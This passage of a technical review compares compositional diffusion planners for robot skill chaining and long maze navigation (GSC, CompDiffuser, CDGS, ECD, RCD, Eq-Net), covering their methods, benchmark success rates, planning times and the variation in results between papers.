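*Compositional Visual Planning via Inference-Time Diffusion Scaling* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces the use of this rule in diffusion models to DiffCollage, a 2023 method for generating large images from smaller ones, and describes GSC as its extension to robot tasks. It proves that the rule holds for finished plans but generally fails for noisy ones. In the example with correlations of 0.8, $x_0$ and $x_2$ have a covariance of 0.64 but are independent once we know $x_1$ exactly. If we know $x_1$ only with added noise of variance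 1, a covariance of 0.32 remains, and at a noise variance of 99 it is 0.63. The Bethe factorisation sets this remaining covariance to zero at every noise level, so early in denoising the composed score misses much of the dependence between distant parts of the plan.

### Results on unseen skeletons

Mishra and colleagues tested GSC in simulation on tasks that Agia and colleagues had introduced. No skill model was trained on a sequence of skills. In the three Hook Reach tasks, the robot uses a hook to fetch a box, and in two of them it then places the box on a rack. In Rearrangement Push, the robot has to use the hook to push a box under a rack that is out of reach, sometimes after moving other boxes. The scores are success rates over 100 trials.

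| Task | Skills in the skeleton | Random search | STAP | GSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hook Reach 1 | 4 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Hook Reach 2 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Hook Reach 3 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Rearrangement Push 1 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Rearrangement Push 2 | 6 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Rearrangement Push 3 | 8 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

On Hook Reach, GSC and STAP performed about equally well. Their scores differ by only a few points, which is within chance for 100 trials. GSC's only clear gain over STAP in this table is on the first Rearrangement Push task. Mishra and colleagues copied the baseline scores from the earlier paper, so the methods were not tested on the same random scenes.

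The drop to 0.18 is larger than length alone would explain. If all the skills in a skeleton were equally reliable, the first two Rearrangement Push tasks would imply a success rate of about 91 or 92% per skill. Eight skills at 92% would all succeed about half the time, but the third task's result implies only 81% per skill. In that task the robot moves three boxes before it picks up the hook and pushes a fourth. Where it puts the first box may not matter until the last skill, six steps later, and that dependence is presumably hard to pass through so many shared states.

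Mishra, He and colleagues later ran GSC with a given skeleton on a similar set of tasks, with 50 trials per task. It scored 0.78 and 0.80 on Hook Reach, 0.88 on a four-skill Rearrangement Push task and 0.64 on a seven-skill one. GSC's performance held up in this second evaluation, although the two research teams share several members.

### A constraint that helped the task

In Constrained Packing, the robot places boxes on a rack one after another without collisions. Mishra and colleagues added one guidance term, which favours plans that place the boxes far apart. They used a weight of 1 for every task with a constraint.

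| Task | Skills | STAP | GSC | GSC with the spacing term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three boxes, one already on the rack | 6 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Three boxes, empty rack | 6 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 1.0 |
| Four boxes, empty rack | 8 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.0 |

Guidance terms in earlier sections often lowered task success somewhat, but here the spacing term raised it, because boxes placed far apart leave room for later ones. For example, four boxes, each 8 centimetres wide, might have to stand in a row on a 40-centimetre rack. If the first two occupy the stretches from 7 to 15 and from 22 to 30 centimetres, 24 centimetres remain free, but in gaps of 7, 7 and 10 centimetres, so only one more box fits. Each placement is valid on its own because it causes no collision, and only the spacing term steers the placing model away from this arrangement.

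The spacing term acts directly on all the placements at every denoising step. Without it, the chain could in principle still leave the free gap that the last placement needs, since the shared states connect that placement to the earlier ones, but the requirement would have to pass back through six skills.

The small gain on the first task fits this explanation. The term only measures distances between boxes that the robot places, so it doesn't include the box already on the rack. Spreading the new boxes could even push them towards that box. The increase from 0.70 to 0.75 may be due to chance, but the other two increases are far too large for that.

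This is weak evidence that a soft constraint reliably restrains a plan. Keeping the boxes apart also helped with the task, and Mishra and colleagues report task success without separately measuring how well the plans satisfied the constraint. The same term could hurt performance in Rearrangement Push, where a box must stand at a particular spot for the hook to reach it.

### What the method needs in advance

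GSC depends on four things that the diffusion models do not supply.

A person or a separate task planner supplies the task skeleton, which specifies the skill model GSC uses at each position. Each model therefore only has to generate ways of performing one skill. Mishra, He and colleagues point out that this greatly reduces mode averaging, and in their tests, chaining without a skeleton failed on most problems.

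The planner must also know the full state, including the pose and size of every object. For tests on a physical robot arm, Mishra and colleagues used an overhead camera and printed markers on the objects to rebuild the scene in a simulator, then planned there. They show the robot recovering when someone disturbs the objects. It does this by checking the state after each skill and planning again from a suitable point in the skeleton. They do not report a success rate for these recovery runs.

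The skill library is fixed at pick, place, push and pull. A new skill needs its own data and model, but the existing models need no retraining. The data for neighbouring skills must overlap. Agia and colleagues state this as a condition on the skeleton, requiring that some action in one skill lead to a state from which the next skill can start. If every recorded pick grips a hammer by the middle of its handle, no sampler can produce a grip that leaves room for a second hand.

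Finally, a success classifier filters the candidate plans. It uses the states before and after a skill to estimate how likely the skill is to succeed, and it is trained on both failed and successful attempts. The planner samples several complete plans, multiplies the estimates for the skills in each plan, and executes the plan with the highest product. Mishra and colleagues call this filtering necessary and show a sampled plan that leaves a box where the hook cannot push it under the rack. The scores in the tables therefore measure sampling and filtering together.

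### From chains to graphs

In a linear chain, every skill passes on the state of the whole scene, so unrelated steps become linked. If a robot moves a cube between picking up a hammer and handing it over, the requirement on the hammer grip has to pass through the model for moving the cube. *Generative Factor Chaining* (Mishra, Chen and Xu, 2024) avoids this by giving each object and each robot arm its own variable. A skill model connects only the variables it involves, and the planner divides only by the marginals of variables that two skills share. The denominator is the square root of the product of the two neighbouring skills' marginals, which is GSC's rule at $\gamma=0.5$.

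The result is a factor graph, a diagram of variables and the models that connect them. The graph can also include constraints that apply at a single moment, such as keeping one cup in a fixed position relative to another for pouring. Two arms can then act in parallel, each with its own chain of skills, with a constraint linking the chains. If both arms lift the same pot, the pot is a shared variable and the planner divides out its marginal.

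On the six Hook Reach and Rearrangement Push tasks, the graph version scored within a few points of GSC, with a best result of 0.25 against 0.18 on the eight-skill task. The gains were larger on tasks with two arms. When one arm had to hand a hammer to the other, which then put it in a box, success rose from 0.41 with GSC to 0.63 with the graph version. In a pouring task, it rose from 0.15 to 0.41. GSC had to solve these two-arm tasks with the parallel steps written out in sequence.

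With skeletons of 16, 18 and 20 skills, the graph version succeeded in 24%, 25% and 21% of trials. Mishra, Chen and Xu present this as robustness to length, and the results do imply a fairly steady success rate of 91 to 93% per skill, but the robot still failed in at least three of every four trials. One reason is that the plan specifies only the states between skills. The arm may be unable to reach a sampled pose, or there may be no collision-free motion between two valid poses.

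Later planners have mostly kept the chain and changed how neighbouring segments are joined. CompDiffuser (2025) trains its local model to condition on the neighbouring segments, so it does not need to divide by a marginal. The 2026 planners of Mishra, He and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues leave the local model unchanged and change the sampling, as does the method in *Refining Compositional Diffusion for Reliable Long-Horizon Planning* (2026). That method, CompDiffuser and the planner of Mishra, He and colleagues still require the user to choose the number of segments before sampling.

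## Repairing disagreement where segments meet

Each segment of a stitched plan can be a good path even when the join between two segments runs into an obstacle. In the room with the pillar, half of the recorded crossings pass at +1 metre and half at −1. Suppose one segment covers the left of the room, the next covers the right, and they share the states beside the pillar. If the first segment takes the upper route and the second takes the lower, the network predicts +1 for the shared states in the first segment and −1 in the second. A sampler that follows the chain formula averages the two predictions and gets 0, the centre of the pillar. This is mode averaging again, but here it comes from a single model that represents both routes correctly.

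Further denoising does not usually repair such a join, because each network predicts the shared states partly from the rest of its own segment. Once the rest of the first segment lies at +1 and the rest of the second at −1, the two predictions for the shared states stay at +1 and −1, so their average stays at 0.

Disagreement becomes more likely as the number of segments grows. If $M$ segments each chose between two routes by an independent coin toss, the chance that all of them agreed would be $2\times(1/2)^M=2^{-(M-1)}$, which is 1/16 for five segments and 1/256 for nine. Real samplers do better because neighbouring networks receive the same noisy values for the shared states. While the noise is high, if those values happen to lean towards +1, both predictions shift towards +1.

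*Refining Compositional Diffusion for Reliable Long-Horizon Planning* measures the effect on a toy problem with routes at +1 and −1 and segments of three variables. At a plan length of 12, ordinary stitching produced a valid plan in 27% of runs. If neighbouring segments share one variable, such a plan has six segments, and choosing each segment's route at random would make only 3% of plans valid. The measured rate corresponds to agreement at about 77% of the joins. With that level of agreement, only 12% of nine-segment plans would be valid.

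### Short recordings and distant goals

Most tests of the remedies use OGBench, a simulated benchmark for planners and policies that learn from fixed recordings and must then reach goals chosen at test time. In its "stitch" maze datasets, each recorded trip covers at most four blocks, while a test route can be up to 30 blocks long (Luo, Mishra and colleagues, 2025, *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition*). The recorded trips start all over the maze, so the planner has examples of the local moves but none of a whole route.

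The robot is a point, a four-legged ant or a humanoid, and the mazes come in Medium, Large and Giant sizes. Each maze has five test pairs of start and goal, with 20 attempts per pair for each random seed. An attempt succeeds if the robot gets within a set distance of the goal.

A segment for the point or the ant has 160 positions and shares 56 with each neighbour. For the Giant maze, Sun and colleagues use plans of eight segments (888 positions) for the point and nine (992 positions) for the ant. The humanoid needs eleven segments of 336 positions.

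The planner usually outputs only positions on the floor, so a simple feedback controller moves the point robot and a learned inverse dynamics model moves the other two robots. If the robot strays too far from its plan, the planner makes a new one, up to ten times per attempt in Sun and colleagues' tests. The success rate therefore reflects the planner, the controller and the replanning together.

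Most methods that do not stitch fail in the Giant mazes. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, the best reinforcement learning method succeeded in 50% of attempts with the point agent and 21% with the ant. Generative Skill Chaining, which averages the overlaps between segments but does nothing to correct disagreement, solved 29% with the point agent and 20% with the ant, although it solved every attempt with the point agent in the Medium and Large mazes.

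### Segments trained to condition on their neighbours

CompDiffuser, the planner that Luo and colleagues introduced, deals with disagreement in training. The training program does the following:

1. Cut a recorded trajectory into overlapping segments and add noise of the same level to all of them.
2. Give the network one noisy segment together with the noisy overlaps from the segments before and after it, and train it to estimate the noise.
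3. For the first and last segments, supply the start or goal state in place of the missing neighbour.

At test time the planner runs copies of this one network along the chain:

1. Draw random noise for every segment.
2. At each noise level, denoise the first segment, given the start state and the current second segment.
3. Move along the chain, conditioning each segment on the freshly denoised segment before it and the noisier one after it. The last segment is conditioned on the goal.
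4. After the final noise level, merge the segments by blending the shared states.

When segments are denoised sequentially, information about the start passes down the whole chain in one sweep, while information about the goal moves back by only one segment per noise level. Luo and colleagues also tried denoising all the segments in parallel, which moves information by one segment per level in both directions. Without replanning, the sequential version solved 53% of attempts in the Giant maze with the point and 27% with the ant, compared with 45% and 18% for the parallel version. Replanning made a larger difference than the order, raising the sequential version's rates to 68% and 65%.

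The blend in step 4 cannot resolve a disagreement between neighbouring segments. Each segment keeps its own copy of the shared states, and the blend moves gradually from one copy to the other. If the copies lie one metre either side of the centre line, the merged path crosses whatever is between them. With the blending curve that Sun and colleagues give for CompDiffuser, 22 of the 56 shared positions would then lie within half a metre of the centre line.

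For the point agent in the Giant maze, success was about the same for any choice from 7 to 12 segments and peaked at 9 or 10. Too few segments leave the positions in the plan far apart, while too many make the path double back on itself to use up the spare positions.

Planning in more dimensions is harder. In the Giant maze, the ant's success rate fell from 65% when the planner generated only floor positions to 41% when it also generated joint positions, and to 28% when it generated velocities as well.

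### Searching a population of plans

Compositional Diffusion with Guided Search (CDGS), the 2026 planner of Mishra and colleagues, keeps an ordinary local model and searches over its combinations. It denoises many complete plans side by side. At each noise level it takes these steps:

1. Compute the composed score, averaging at the overlaps, and take one denoising step. Then add noise to return to the previous level, and repeat this several times.
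2. Compute the clean estimate of every plan.
3. Rate every segment of each clean estimate by how probable it is under the local model.
4. Keep the best-rated plans, copy them to refill the population, and move to the next noise level.

The first step is called resampling. After a single denoising step, the first segment contains no information about the sixth, and each repetition carries information roughly one segment further along the chain. Resampling is similar to the Langevin steps described earlier, which also repeat at a fixed noise level.

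Computing an exact probability for step 3 would take too long, so CDGS uses a proxy. It runs each clean segment through the deterministic sampler in reverse, adding noise instead of removing it, and records how sharply the network's noise estimate changes along the path. The path curves more sharply for improbable segments than for probable ones.

Mishra and colleagues define $g$ as the total change in the noise estimate for a segment, so a large $g$ means the segment is improbable. They rate a plan by the product of $e^{-g}$ over its segments. As printed, this formula gives bad plans low ratings, but they write that bad plans have high ratings and that the search keeps the lowest-rated ones. An implementation should keep the plans with the smallest total $g$.

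Resampling provides most of the benefit in the Giant mazes. In Mishra and colleagues' own tests, plain averaging scored 29%, 20% and 5% with the point, ant and humanoid agents. Resampling alone raised these scores to 78%, 82% and 47%, and pruning added another 9, 3 and 8 percentage points.

Pruning seems to need resampling because it can only choose among plans already in the population. If one plan in 16 is consistent, a population of 40 has a 92% chance of containing at least one consistent plan, but if only one in 256 is, the chance falls to about 14%. In the manipulation tests too, neither a larger population nor more resampling rounds was enough by itself.

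This method takes extra computing time because every plan goes through several network evaluations at every noise level. The repeated copying also tends to fill the population with versions of a single route, as happens with the particle methods described earlier.

### One energy for the whole plan

Sun and colleagues trace the trouble to a term that stitching leaves out. Let $y$ be a state at the edge of a segment, supplied by its neighbour, and let $x$ be a state inside the segment. Suppose the network predicts $a\,y$ for $x$. The energy

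$$E(x,y)=\tfrac12\,(x-a\,y)^2$$

measures how far the segment is from its own prediction, and the two downhill directions are

$$-\frac{\partial E}{\partial x}=-(x-a\,y),\qquad -\frac{\partial E}{\partial y}=a\,(x-a\,y)$$

Stitching applies the first and drops the second. It moves $x$ towards the prediction but does not adjust $y$ in response to the error in $x$. The stitched field is therefore $(-(x-ay),\,0)$.

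This field fails the same symmetry test as the averaged scores of Generative Skill Chaining. Its first component changes with $y$ at rate $a$ and its second changes with $x$ at rate 0, so the stitched field is not the gradient of any function unless $a=0$. We can also add up the field along the edges of a square, from $(0,0)$ through $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$ and back, which gives $-a$. If the field were the gradient of a log-probability, the total would be 0, because the path ends where it starts.

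Stitching applies only the push on $x$, but when there are two routes, the pull on $y$ helps an unsettled edge move towards the same route as the inside of the segment. Suppose the network predicts $\tanh(2y)$ for $x$, which is close to +1 or −1 unless $y$ is near 0, and the inside has settled at $x=-1$. If the edge is still unsettled at $y=0.2$, the energy pulls it down towards that route with strength 2.4. If the edge has already settled at $y=1$, the pull on it is only 0.3, and the energy mainly pushes $x$ upwards, with strength 2.0.

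The Energy-based Compositional Diffuser (ECD) adds up such energies over all segments and uses the gradient as a correction to CompDiffuser. For each segment at each noise level, it does the following:

1. Take CompDiffuser's denoising step.
2. Compute the residual, which is the difference between the noisy segment and the network's prediction for it at that noise level.
3. Move the segment towards the prediction.
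4. Compute the pull of the residual on the edge states, and move those states too.

The planner generates 40 candidates in this way, ranks them by how well neighbouring segments match at the joins, and executes the best. CompDiffuser uses the same ranking in Sun and colleagues' tests, so the comparison isolates the effect of the correction.

Computing the pull exactly requires differentiating through the network. ECD approximates it by assuming that each state depends directly only on the states just before and after it, which reduces the calculation to linear equations that can be solved in time proportional to the segment's length. The approximation performed almost as well in the Giant maze, where the exact version solved 86% of attempts with the point and the approximate one 84%, and both solved 82% with the ant. (These figures come from the paper's table, which matches its main results.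 The paper's text gives 92% against 91% and 89% against 87%.) The approximation is most accurate at low noise and could be poor for tasks with contact, where what is feasible may depend on more than the neighbouring states.

The energy does not make the whole sampler a true score-based sampler, because the sampler still includes CompDiffuser's step. Sun and colleagues prove that a small enough exact correction never raises the energy, but they acknowledge that the energy is not the true log-probability of long trajectories. Low energy means that the segments fit together according to the local model, but the robot may still not reach the goal.

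### Guidance by reconstruction

Refining Compositional Diffusion (RCD) adds a guidance term that works much like a reward, except that it comes from the local model itself. At each denoising step:

1. Average the segments' noise estimates at the overlaps and compute the clean estimate of the whole plan.
2. Add a moderate amount of noise to this estimate, denoise each segment separately in one step, and merge the results into a reconstructed plan.
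3. Compute the reconstruction error, which is the squared distance between the clean estimate and the reconstructed plan.
4. Compute the overlap error, which is the average squared difference between neighbouring segments' reconstructions of their shared states.
5. Take the gradient of the reconstruction error plus half the overlap error, rescale it so that its largest entry is 1, and subtract it from the next step with a small weight.

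The idea is that the network can restore a plan that resembles the recordings but will change one that doesn't. In the pillar example, when the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the exact two-route formula for a single height gives an average reconstruction error of 0.07 for a plan at +1 and 0.64 for a plan at 0. With a standard deviation of 3 metres, the errors are about 0.9 and 0.09, so the plan at 0 now has the lower error. This happens because, at that noise level, the reconstruction is close to the average of the two routes, which is the pillar's centre, whatever the plan was.

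The noise level in step 2 had little effect in the Giant maze. As it varied from 10% to 60% of the noise steps, success stayed between 98% and 100% with the point and between 81% and 89% with the ant. A segment of 160 positions gives the network much more evidence about the route than a single height does, so the network can probably still identify the route at higher noise.

The two errors catch different failures. If a shared state is at 0 and both neighbours reconstruct it at +1, the reconstruction error is 1 and the overlap error is 0. If one neighbour reconstructs it at +1 and the other at −1, the merged value is 0 and the reconstruction error misses the problem, but the overlap error is 4. An ablation (a test that removes components one at a time) gives these success rates in the Giant maze:

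| Guidance | Point | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 56% |
| Overlap error only | 59% | 56% |
| Reconstruction error only | 95% | 79% |
| Both | 100% | 89% |

The overlap error does nothing on its own, because neighbouring segments can match where they overlap and still pass through a wall. It adds 5 to 10 points when combined with the reconstruction error.

### Checking the plans against the walls

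Success rates depend on replanning and control as well as plan quality, so *Refining Compositional Diffusion for Reliable Long-Horizon Planning* also checks, before the robot moves, how many plans avoid the maze walls. It checks 20 plans for each of the five test pairs in a Giant maze. With the ant, 15% to 60% of CompDiffuser's plans avoided the walls, depending on the pair, and RCD had the highest share on every pair. With the point, CompDiffuser's share was 10% on its worst pair, while CDGS ranged from 15% to 100% and RCD from 85% to 100%.

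A second check tests whether the guidance objective can identify bad plans. It takes 100 unguided CompDiffuser plans for each robot, sorts them by their combined error, and counts the clear plans in each fifth:

| Combined error | Lowest fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 95% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 15% |
| Ant | 95% | 70% | 25% | 10% | 5% |

Overall, 52% of the unguided plans for the point and 41% of those for the ant were clear of the walls. Drawing 100 unguided plans and using one from the lowest fifth would therefore avoid the walls 95% of the time, but the planner would have to generate five times as many plans.

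The overlap error identified colliding plans better than the reconstruction error did, but it was useless as the only guidance. This is probably because a guidance gradient has to turn a bad plan into a good one, not just tell the two apart. Reducing the overlap error can remove the visible disagreement at the join while the path still goes through the wall.

RCD's main results also depend on CompDiffuser's training. With a local model that does not condition on its neighbours, RCD raised success in the Giant maze from 28% to 51% for the point agent and from 22% to 59% for the ant. These gains are large, but with CompDiffuser's network RCD reached 100% and 89%.

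### When a constraint leaves only a rare route

Guidance towards probable plans may conflict with a constraint. Suppose, as before, that one recorded crossing in a thousand takes a wide detour at +3 or −3 metres, and that people now stand on both of the usual routes, so the detour is the only acceptable plan. With half a metre of noise, the exact formula gives the detour a reconstruction error of about 1.25, roughly twice that of the path through the pillar, because the reconstruction often pulls the path back to a usual route. A network that works on whole segments would probably do this less often, but the guidance term can still oppose a constraint that requires a rare plan.

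The toy problem offers some evidence on this. The test forces one variable in the middle of the plan to a value that the training data rarely or never contains, and counts a plan as valid if all the other free variables stay on one route. RCD's plans were valid in 92% of runs both with no forced value and with a forced value of 0, in 84% at 1.5, and in 78% at 2.0. Ordinary stitching produced valid plans in 23 to 27% of runs throughout. Unusual constraints therefore spoiled some of RCD's joins but not most. The test excludes the forced variable, so it does not show whether the robot could get to the forced position and back.

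### Agreement between clean estimates of video segments

The 2026 visual planner of Zhang and colleagues plans with short video clips instead of lists of positions. It enforces agreement where clips overlap using their clean estimates, because the chain formula holds for finished plans but generally not for noisy ones. Each step computes a clean estimate of every clip, measures how much neighbouring estimates differ on their shared frames, and passes corrections along the chain to reduce the difference.

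Suppose two segments hold separate copies of a shared state, each with independent noise of standard deviation 2 metres. The noisy copies typically differ by about 2.8 metres even if the finished segments would match perfectly, so a penalty on that difference would mostly act on the noise. Clean estimates have most of the noise removed, so any remaining difference is more likely to be a real disagreement.

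The overlap error in RCD measures the same kind of mismatch, also on denoised segments. It failed in the mazes when it was the only guidance, which is a reason for caution about methods that only enforce agreement. But agreement at the edges may help more in video than in a maze, because a shared frame shows the whole scene, while a shared position gives little information about which corridor the rest of a segment follows.

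### Success and planning time in the Giant mazes

The RCD and ECD papers both report success and planning time. RCD's tests ran on an Nvidia H100 and ECD's on an RTX 5090, so the times are comparable only within each paper. The table gives the figures for the point first and the ant second.

| Tested in | Method | Success | Seconds of planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Refining Compositional Diffusion for Reliable Long-Horizon Planning* | CompDiffuser | 69% / 67% | 8.0 / 8.9 |
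| | CDGS | 74% / 83% | 44.7 / 56.7 |
| | RCD | 100% / 89% | 4.9 / 4.6 |
| Sun and colleagues | Generative Skill Chaining | 39% / 36% | 5 / 20 |
| | CompDiffuser | 77% / 72% | 8 / 17 |
| | CDGS, 4 resampling rounds | 69% / 78% | 14 / 46 |
| | CDGS, 8 resampling rounds | 68% / 82% | 29 / 168 |
| | ECD | 84% / 82% | 8 / 25 |

RCD plans faster than CompDiffuser despite its extra network evaluation and gradient, because it processes all the segments in one batch while CompDiffuser processes them in order. CDGS is the slowest in both papers. Doubling its resampling rounds did not improve the point agent's score and raised the ant's by 4 points, but more than tripled the planning time.

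ECD improves modestly on CompDiffuser, by 7 points with the point agent over three seeds and by 10 points with the ant. The ant results varied between seeds by 9 points for CompDiffuser and 6 for ECD, so chance could account for much of that gain. RCD's improvements of 31 and 22 points are too large for chance to explain.

RCD's gains are smaller outside the mazes. When a simulated arm had to arrange two, three or four cubes, RCD solved 85%, 60% and 55% of the tasks, compared with 75%, 51% and 48% for CompDiffuser. When the ant had to push a ball to a goal, the gain was 3 points. Part of the reason is that some controllers often fail to follow even good plans. On recorded paths, which are feasible by construction, the ant's usual controller ended within one unit of the right place 93% of the time. A controller working from camera images did so 30% of the time, and the ball ended up in the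 right place 33% of the time.

### The same method in different papers

The scores of CompDiffuser and CDGS vary between papers, even in the same mazes. The table shows success rates in the Giant mazes.

| Method and robot | Luo and colleagues | Mishra and colleagues | Sun and colleagues | *Refining Compositional Diffusion for Reliable Long-Horizon Planning* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompDiffuser, point | 68% | 68% | 77% | 69% |
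| CompDiffuser, ant | 65% | 65% | 72% | 67% |
| CDGS, point | not tested | 87% | 69% | 74% |
| CDGS, ant | not tested | 85% | 78% | 83% |

The CompDiffuser figures in the first two columns match because Mishra and colleagues copied their baseline scores from earlier papers, so they are not a replication. One plausible cause of the lower CDGS scores is that the other two papers ran CDGS on CompDiffuser's network, while Mishra and colleagues trained their own local model, which generates states and actions. Sun and colleagues are unlikely to have made a simple mistake in running CDGS, because they used the official code and two of them helped create the method.

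Small differences in test rules can affect scores as much as the choice of method. In the Large maze, Sun and colleagues gave the ant 1,000 time steps to reach the goal, while the RCD tests allowed 2,000. CompDiffuser scored 74% with the shorter limit and 89% with the longer one. The time limit can't explain every difference, because CDGS dropped from 71% to 63% with the longer limit and scored 88% in its own paper.

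Scores for the humanoid in the Giant maze also differ widely between papers. CompDiffuser scored 67% in Luo and colleagues' tests and 44% in the RCD tests, and Mishra and colleagues quote it at 64%. RCD scored 62%, 18 points above CompDiffuser in the same tests but below the 67% that Luo and colleagues measured for CompDiffuser. CDGS scored below CompDiffuser in two of the papers, at 55% against 64% in Mishra and colleagues' table and 35% against 44% in the RCD tests, so its search does not always help.

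A difference of 10 points between two papers is weak evidence of which method is better. In the CDGS paper, CDGS scored 87% and 85% against ECD's 84% and 82%. When Sun and colleagues ran both, CDGS scored lower than ECD with the point and about the same with the ant. Comparisons within a paper, on the same network and with the same rules, are more reliable, though each comes from a team testing its own method.

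Some conclusions still have fairly strong support. Plain averaging did worst with both the point and the ant in every paper, at 20 to 39%, so the joins do cause failures. With the point, RCD scored 100% and no other method scored above 87% in any of these papers, so its advantage there is probably real. With the ant, RCD's 89% is close to CDGS's own 85%, and the main difference is that RCD plans about ten times faster. Neither the RCD nor the ECD paper tests the other's method, but a direct comparison would be easy because both methods could run on the same CompDiffuser network.

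## Testing a composed planner on goals absent from its training data

In OGBench's Giant maze, no recording joins a test route's start to its goal, and the route is several times longer than any recording. When a planner fails there, the score alone does not show whether it cannot join recorded pieces at all or can join two but not eight. A useful test changes only one of these two conditions at a time.

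### What can be new about a goal

Suppose some recordings go from room A to room B and others from room B to room C, but none covers both moves. No recording passes through the door to room D.

| What is new | Example | What the recordings must contain |
|---|---|---|
| The pair of start and goal | From A to C | Both moves, with shared states in room B |
| The length of the plan | Through twelve rooms in a row | Every move between neighbouring rooms |
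| The order of known skills | Put the hook down, then pick up the box | Each skill, ending in states from which the next can start |
| The combination of constraints | Above the pillar and within the speed limit | Moves that can make up a plan satisfying both |
| A transition | From B to D | The move itself, which is missing |

Composed planners are designed for the first four rows. In earlier sections, the mazes illustrated new pairs and longer plans, Generative Skill Chaining (GSC) illustrated new orders, and the ring between two circles illustrated new combinations of constraints. A new transition is different because joining recorded pieces cannot produce it.

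### A goal that no recording leads to

If we ask for a plan from A to D, the sampler still returns one. It overwrites the last state with D at every denoising step, so the plan ends at D regardless of what the network outputs. The network fills in the earlier states.

For example, suppose a corridor has positions 0, 1, 2 and 4. The only recorded moves go from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2, and the planner must get from 0 to 4 in two moves. The first segment starts at 0, so the model puts the middle state at 1. The second segment ends at 4, and the recorded move that ends closest to 4 is the one from 1 to 2, so the model again puts the middle state at 1. The resulting plan is 0, 1, 4, and its last move is three times as long as any recorded one. Because the two segments agree on their shared state, a planner that ranks candidates by how well segments match at the joins would give this plan a perfect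 score. A reconstruction check would penalize it, because the model would move the last state from 4 back to 2.

The sampler returns the same plan whether D lies behind an unlocked door that nobody used or behind a wall, because nothing in the recordings distinguishes the two cases. The robot may well reach D through the door, but it will collide with the wall.

Mishra and colleagues show two plans of this kind in their 2026 paper on Compositional Diffusion with Guided Search (CDGS). In one, a cube moves under a rack during a push with a hook, although the geometry of the push makes that impossible. They attribute this motion to averaging towards the goal state. In the other, the robot puts down a hook that it never picked up.

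CDGS prunes its population of plans to remove such errors, which works if the population also contains a valid plan. However, each pruning step keeps the best fifth of the population, so 10 plans out of 50 or 20 out of 100 survive even if every plan is impossible. Like GSC, CDGS also needs the recordings of neighbouring skills to overlap, and Mishra and colleagues collected 10,000 random transitions for each skill to make this likely.

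A planner needs a threshold before it can report that it has found no plan. One option is the 99th percentile of the improbability $g$, which CDGS already uses for ranking, measured on recorded segments held out of training. The planner would then reject any plan whose worst segment exceeds that threshold. For plans with seven independent segments, this would wrongly reject about 7% of good plans. Using the worst segment is safer than using the total, which can hide one impossible move. Nine easy segments at $g=0.8$ and one impossible move at 2.5 total 9.7, while ten ordinary segments at $g=1$ total 10.

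Asking for too short a plan has the same effect even when the goal is reachable. If we allow only one move from A to C, the sampler returns a jump that appears in no recording. CDGS needs the user to supply the goal state and the plan length. Mishra and colleagues suggest generating plans of several lengths and choosing among them, and a threshold on the worst segment would also help with that choice.

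### Why diffusion planners copy their recordings

A planner that generates the whole trajectory at once often fails to recombine moves from its training data, even when the data contain every move it needs. In *What Do You Need for Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Planning?*, Clark and Shkurti (2025) found that the two most common networks, the U-Net used in Diffuser and a Transformer called DiT, mostly reproduced training trajectories.

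To measure copying, they describe each trajectory by a set of simple facts, such as which intersections it passes through or which cube ends up at which height. A generated trajectory counts as memorised if one recording contains all of its facts, and as novel otherwise. They also check whether it is complete, meaning that it has as many facts as a recording, because a plan could combine two recordings and still stop halfway.

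They trace recombination to two properties of the network. Write $M_k[\tau](s)$ for the network's output at position $s$ of the trajectory and noise step $k$:

$$M_k[\tau](s)=M_k[\tau|_{\Omega_s}](s),\qquad M_k[U\tau]=U\,M_k[\tau]$$

The first equation is locality, meaning that the output at $s$ depends only on a window $\Omega_s$ of nearby positions. The second is shift equivariance, so shifting every state by the same number of places, written $U$, shifts the output in the same way. The planner can then use a behaviour learned near the start of a recording just as readily near the end of a plan.

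Suppose the only two recordings go from A through B to E and from F through B to C, and we want a plan from A to C. A network whose output depends on the whole list of states can learn that trips starting at A end at E. A local network has to denoise the states just after B from their neighbours, which are compatible with going on to either E or C. Position matters too. If the first recording reaches B at position 30 and the second at position 90, a network that uses absolute position may have learned the exit to C only for position 90, while the new plan reaches B at position 30.

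The goal can still affect the start of a plan when the denoiser is local. If each output depends on one neighbour on either side, influence travels one position per denoising step, much as it travels one segment per step in a stitched plan.

Clark and Shkurti built a network with both properties, Eq-Net, by stacking small convolutions without the downsampling that breaks shift equivariance in a U-Net. They trained on 316 recordings in a maze with about 705,000 possible shortest routes from corner to corner. Nearly all the plans from each network reached the far corner, but none of the U-Net's routes were new, compared with about 2% of DiT's and about 80% of Eq-Net's. Eq-Net still repeated recorded routes far more often than a planner that recombined moves freely, which would do so only about once in 2,200 plans.

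For a test with chosen goals, they used a smaller maze and about 200 recorded random walks between points on its edge. They tested the planner on every pair of edge points that never appeared in the same recording, fixing the start and goal by overwriting those states during denoising. They also trained two networks with roughly one property each, by adding position labels to Eq-Net and by training the U-Net on randomly shifted copies of the recordings.

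| Network | Local | Shift equivariant | Held-out problems completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | No | No | 0% |
| U-Net, shifted recordings | No | Approximately | 0.4% |
| Eq-Net, position labels | Yes | No | 13.4% |
| Eq-Net | Yes | Yes | 83.8% |

Locality matters more than shift equivariance here, but neither helps much without the other. Eq-Net found about 117 distinct successful paths, compared with 11 for the version with position labels. In a test on a physical robot arm, the models trained on just three recordings and had to pick up a cube in one area and place it in another, a combination that no single recording showed. Eq-Net succeeded in 77% of attempts, and the U-Net and DiT never succeeded.

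Smaller convolutions gave more recombination but slightly less reliable plans. As Clark and Shkurti shrank the convolutions, the share of novel routes rose from 51% to 97%, while the completion rate fell from 99.1% to 96.5%. The sampling temperature had little effect on novelty until it was high enough to ruin the plans. Stopping training early helped somewhat.

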